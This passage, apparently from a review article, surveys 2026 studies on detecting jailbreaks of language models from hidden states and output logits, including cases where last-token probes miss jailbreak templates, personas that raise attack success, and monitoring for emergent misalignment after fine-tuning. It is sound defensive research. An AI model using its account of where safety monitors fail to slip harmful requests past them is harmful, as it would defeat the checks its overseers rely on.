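Lin and colleagues compared this score with results from more than 7,000 conventional tests on over 40 models. They report that the two rankings agreed significantly, although the agreement weakened somewhat as they added models. They also report that their method used less than 1% of the tokens and running time. The score can still be badly wrong for individual models. Llama 3 8B had ratios of 0.08 and 0.24, compared with 0.74 and 1.42 for Llama 2 13B, but Llama 3 did slightly better in the conventional tests (80.0 against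 75.4).

The ranking of models also depends on the choice of conversations. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between different sets of jailbreaks was 0.54, which means that about 23% of model pairs swapped places from one set to another.

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a model towards safe replies and, separately, towards harmful ones, and concluded that JSS gives a robust early warning of declining safety. When training made the model safer, the separation between jailbreaks and ideal refusals changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs, by a median of 4.4 training steps. It changed before the rate of unsafe replies in 45% of runs and after it in 48%. The evidence for an early warning is therefore stronger for refusals than for harmful replies.

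The score probably reflects a model's tendency to refuse more than it reflects instability. The separation between jailbreaks and ideal refusals correlated at 0.54 to 0.70 with the probability that the model's next word would express refusal. The two kinds of conversation also contain different assistant replies, so any model that represents what it reads would show some separation.

### Token paths and missed jailbreaks

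A path can also help monitor individual prompts. Many safety monitors read only the last token of the prompt, which works poorly when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with other text. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied this problem with probes trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, and tested them on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, both alone and inside jailbreak templates. The false-alarm columns in the table come from the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones.

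| Model | Plain requests caught, last token | Jailbreaks caught, last token | Jailbreaks caught, token path | False alarms, last token | False alarms, token path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The token-path detector caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo. It also raised fewer false alarms than the probe, so it did not catch these jailbreaks simply by flagging more prompts.

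Larger probes still missed many jailbreaks. Each original probe first compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo. The original probes discarded most of the average difference between the hidden states of missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Only 2.4–3.5% of the squared length of that difference lay in the 64 dimensions a probe could use, compared with an expected 1.6% for a random direction among 4,096 dimensions.

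Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. Software could locate the original request inside the template in 279 missed jailbreaks across the three models, and the probe reacted to the request in all of them. But the probe also reacted to at least one token in every harmless XSTest prompt, which weakens this evidence. A detector that used the highest score from any token would have a false-alarm rate of 100% on those prompts.

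The token-path detector avoids this by looking at all the tokens of the user's message together. It compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Each model assumes that a path switches between two modes, each with its own typical values. The score for a path z of T tokens is

s(z) = (1/T) [log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z)]

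If a 50-token prompt has a log-likelihood of −5,000 under the harmful model and −5,020 under the harmless one, its score is 0.4. Doda set the threshold using only plain prompts, so the detector had no jailbreaks to learn from.

The results show that the last token's hidden state can miss information present earlier in the prompt, but this doesn't necessarily indicate instability. The last words of a jailbreak template often have little to do with the harmful request, so the last hidden state may just reflect that unrelated text. The order of the states may not matter either, since much of the score could come from the regions they occupy. Shuffling the states before scoring them would test this. Putting harmless requests inside the same templates would test how the detector responds to the templates themselves, which the XSTest false alarms do not show. Doda describes the method as a diagnostic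 tool rather than a finished detector.

### Layer paths and position

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested more directly whether movement matters. They followed the last prompt token through the layers of nine models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts from seven safety benchmarks. At each layer, they measured the hidden state's margin, which is its position relative to a border between safe and unsafe prompts. They did this in three ways, the simplest of which is

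m(h) = ‖h − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖h − μ_safe‖

where μ_unsafe and μ_safe are the average hidden states of the two classes at that layer. A negative margin means that the state is closer to the unsafe average. The other two margins used the state's nearest neighbours and a linear classifier.

They then summarized each path's position, movement and shape. For example, one prompt might have margins of 1, −1, −3 and −2 over four layers, and another 5, 3, 1 and 2. Both move a total of 4 units towards the unsafe side, but the first is on that side for three of the four layers and the second never reaches it. The two prompts would therefore score the same on measures of movement but differently on measures of position.

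| Summaries used | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, held-out benchmarks | Harmful prompts caught at 5% false alarms, three hardest benchmarks held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 0.900 | 0.795 | 27.2% |
| Shape | 0.851 | 0.776 | 16.7% |
| Position | 0.954 | 0.898 | 29.8% |
| Position and movement | 0.955 | 0.898 | 30.4% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 | 29.1% |

Adding movement to position made almost no difference, but using many layers helped, especially at low false-alarm rates. On familiar benchmarks, the full method caught 64.3% of harmful prompts at a 3% false-alarm rate and 75.0% at 5%, compared with 56.4% and 68.6% for the best single layer. A classifier that combined each layer's linear score did almost as well, at 64.1% and 74.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on describing the path.

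A neural network given only the displacements reached an AUROC of 0.897 on held-out benchmarks, about the same as the full method's 0.898. This seems to favour movement, but the displacements add up to the total change in position from the first layer to the last, so the network may have used them to infer where the path ended.

Unfamiliar data remained difficult for every method, and a detector that looks best on familiar prompts may be a poor choice for new ones. When Sim and Park held out each of the three hardest benchmarks in turn, the distance to the class averages alone caught 37.5% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 29.1% for the full method. The linear classifier separated the training data much more sharply than the distance measure did, but it kept only 31% of that separation on the new data, while the distance measure kept 95% of its own.

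The experiment is good evidence that layer paths predict whether people would label a prompt as unsafe. It does not show that the paths predict jailbreaks, because the labels describe the prompts rather than the models' replies.

### Personas and attack success

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares successful jailbreaks with failed ones, keeping each attack fixed and changing only the system prompt, the instructions that set up a model before a conversation. Five prompts gave the model a persona, such as open or conscientious, and a sixth condition used no persona. In Llama 2 7B, the conscientious persona raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58% but left another's unchanged, so the persona was not generally unsafe.

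The researchers then looked for an internal explanation in Llama 2 13B. They ran 50 harmful requests in each of the six conditions and recorded the hidden state of the last token before the reply. A linear probe trained on these 300 cases separated successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUROC of up to 0.976. The researchers then projected the hidden states onto the axis defined by the probe's weights and averaged the projections within each condition. The six averages had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack success rates, which ranged from 6% to 38%.

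The correlation of 0.94 is weaker evidence than it appears. The probe learned the axis from the outcomes of the same experiment, so a condition with more successful attacks should have a higher average projection if the probe works at all. The correlation is also based on only six points, and under the usual assumptions its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.99. The high AUROC may also be inflated. The researchers balanced the outcomes between training and test data, but this does not keep the six versions of a request together, so the probe could learn from one condition that a particular request tends to succeed and recognize it in another.

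A better test used 15 role prompts that people had shared online, including one for a philosophy tutor and one for a performance engineer. Attack success ranged from 4% to 64% across these prompts. The axis learned from the personality prompts still separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.890, but the correlation between average projection and success rate fell to 0.61. The projection accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rate between prompts, compared with 88% before.

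The first analysis gave similar results in Llama 2 7B, with an AUROC of 0.908 and a correlation of 0.98. However, the test on role prompts covered only the 13B model, and both models were tested with the same attack, so the predictive evidence is narrow. Yuna Park and colleagues say their results do not establish a causal role for the axis.

### The first five tokens as a baseline

An internal measure is worth the extra access only if it predicts failures better than the model's outputs do. In a separate study, Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tried to predict jailbreak success from output logits alone. They used four models, three attacks and 60 harmful requests for each combination, or 720 replies in total. At each generated token t, they calculated

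S(t) = μ_comply(t) − μ_refuse(t)

where μ_comply and μ_refuse are the average logits of the ten highest-scoring tokens on two fixed lists. One list comes from phrases such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and the other from phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". A positive score means that the model favours compliance.

The average score over the first five tokens separated successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for checking the reply for refusal keywords and 0.680 for the score just before the first token. Pooling all 720 replies probably overstates the method's performance, because success rates ranged from 5% to 80% across the combinations, and a score can raise its AUROC by telling the combinations apart. Within each combination, the five-token average had a mean AUROC of 0.717. For one attack on Qwen, it was 0.550, little better than chance.

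Junyoung Park and colleagues also tested hidden states from the same replies. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models.

| Signal | First token | First three tokens | First five tokens | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output logits | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.744 |
| Projection on a harmful-minus-harmless direction | 0.725 | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.826 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.803 | 0.790 |

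Hidden states therefore contained extra information. After five tokens, the projection scored 0.06 higher than the logits, and the trained classifier scored 0.11 higher. Part of the classifier's advantage may come from training on labelled outcomes, which the logit score does not use. On the pooled replies, a classifier trained on 13 features of the logit curve reached an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.758 for the curve's average.

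The researchers also tried a rule that stops a reply if the score has not turned negative within the first five tokens. The rule cut the attacks' overall success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% and stopped no replies to ordinary harmless questions. To control for the attacks' wording, they put harmless requests into the same attack formats, and the rule stopped 46.0% of the replies. Much of the signal therefore came from the format of the attack rather than the harmful request. A stricter version of the rule reduced the share to 12.6%. The original rule also prevented none of the multi-turn attack's successes.

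### Abrupt failure in long conversations

Failures in long conversations might develop differently. An exploratory forum post followed Llama 3.1 70B through 26 conversations. In 14, the model had instructions never to use contractions, and the other 12 were jailbreak attempts. The model broke its instructions in 21 conversations, and the post classifies 20 of these failures as sharp transitions, which happened most often around turn 10.

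The post interprets this as a sudden change of internal state, but the change could also have been gradual. The post recorded hidden states only every five turns, so a change that took four turns could look like a single jump. A gradual change could also produce an abrupt failure, because a reply either contains a contraction, which breaks the rule, or does not.

Hidden states from two of the 80 layers predicted with 85.7% accuracy whether a conversation would fail. That figure matches 12 correct predictions in the 14 conversations about contractions, where always predicting failure would have been right nine times. Choosing two layers from 80 after seeing so few outcomes could easily produce this result by chance. The post also reported no rise in variance before the failures, although variance often rises in systems near a tipping point. It included no interventions, so its findings are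 at most hypotheses for a larger study.

### Generic scores and named directions

Displacement and turning angles can reveal changes that nobody anticipated, but not what has changed. Researchers can instead choose a property in advance, such as harmfulness, and measure the hidden state's projection onto a direction that represents it. Sim and Park's margins similarly measure position relative to labelled examples of safe and unsafe prompts.

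*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses named directions to track seven traits across training steps. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The paper compares its monitor with a single "evil" direction, built from the average difference in activations between evil and helpful replies.

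| Monitor | AUROC | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 0.989 | 1.8% (4) | 2.0% (5) |
| One "evil" direction | 0.939 | 3.7% (8) | 25.5% (64) |

The 0.05 difference in AUROC corresponds to almost 13 times as many false alarms. Other classifiers based on the single direction reduced false alarms to 8.4% but missed about 15% or more of the misaligned cases. Named directions can therefore work very well, but a single direction may not be enough.

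A named direction is also easier to interpret than a generic score. If the projection on an "evil" direction rises during fine-tuning, developers have some idea of what to look for in the training data. The rise would show that the model has learned something undesirable, but this could happen through a smooth, stable change in its hidden states. A monitor can also miss problems outside its named traits.

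### Telling content from instability

Path separation measures how far apart the paths of two groups of prompts are, whereas instability is how far one prompt's path moves when its wording changes slightly. Suppose a model refuses when a hidden state is below 0 on some axis and complies when it is above 0. One jailbreak lies at 10 and moves by at most 1 when reworded, while another lies at 1 and moves by up to 5. Both succeed as first written, but only the second can fail when reworded. A detector based on position would score the first as the clearer failure, although it is more stable.

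Yuna Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each personality prompt. In Llama 2 7B, projections on the learned axis varied much less between paraphrases of one personality than between personalities. In Llama 2 13B, the personality accounted for about 74% of the variation in attack success. This suggests the meaning of the system prompt mattered more than its exact wording. Wording still had some effect. The original prompt for an agreeable persona gave an attack success rate of 6%, while its paraphrases averaged 18.4%.

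Several controls would help separate content from instability. Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates tests whether a detector responds to the template. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same request removes differences in topic, provided that no request has versions in both the training and test data. A text-only classifier would show whether the hidden states add anything. They may not, since text embeddings matched a linear probe in Mishra and colleagues' tests.

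To test instability directly, researchers could reword each jailbreak in many harmless ways and divide the spread of its hidden states by their average distance from the border between refusal and compliance. This ratio is 0.1 for the first jailbreak in the example and 5 for the second. If instability causes jailbreaks, the ratio should predict the success of new attacks better than position or output logits alone. Researchers would then need an intervention that reduces the spread without changing the average position. Pushing hidden states along a refusal direction cannot show whether instability matters, because any change it causes in refusal comes from moving the position.
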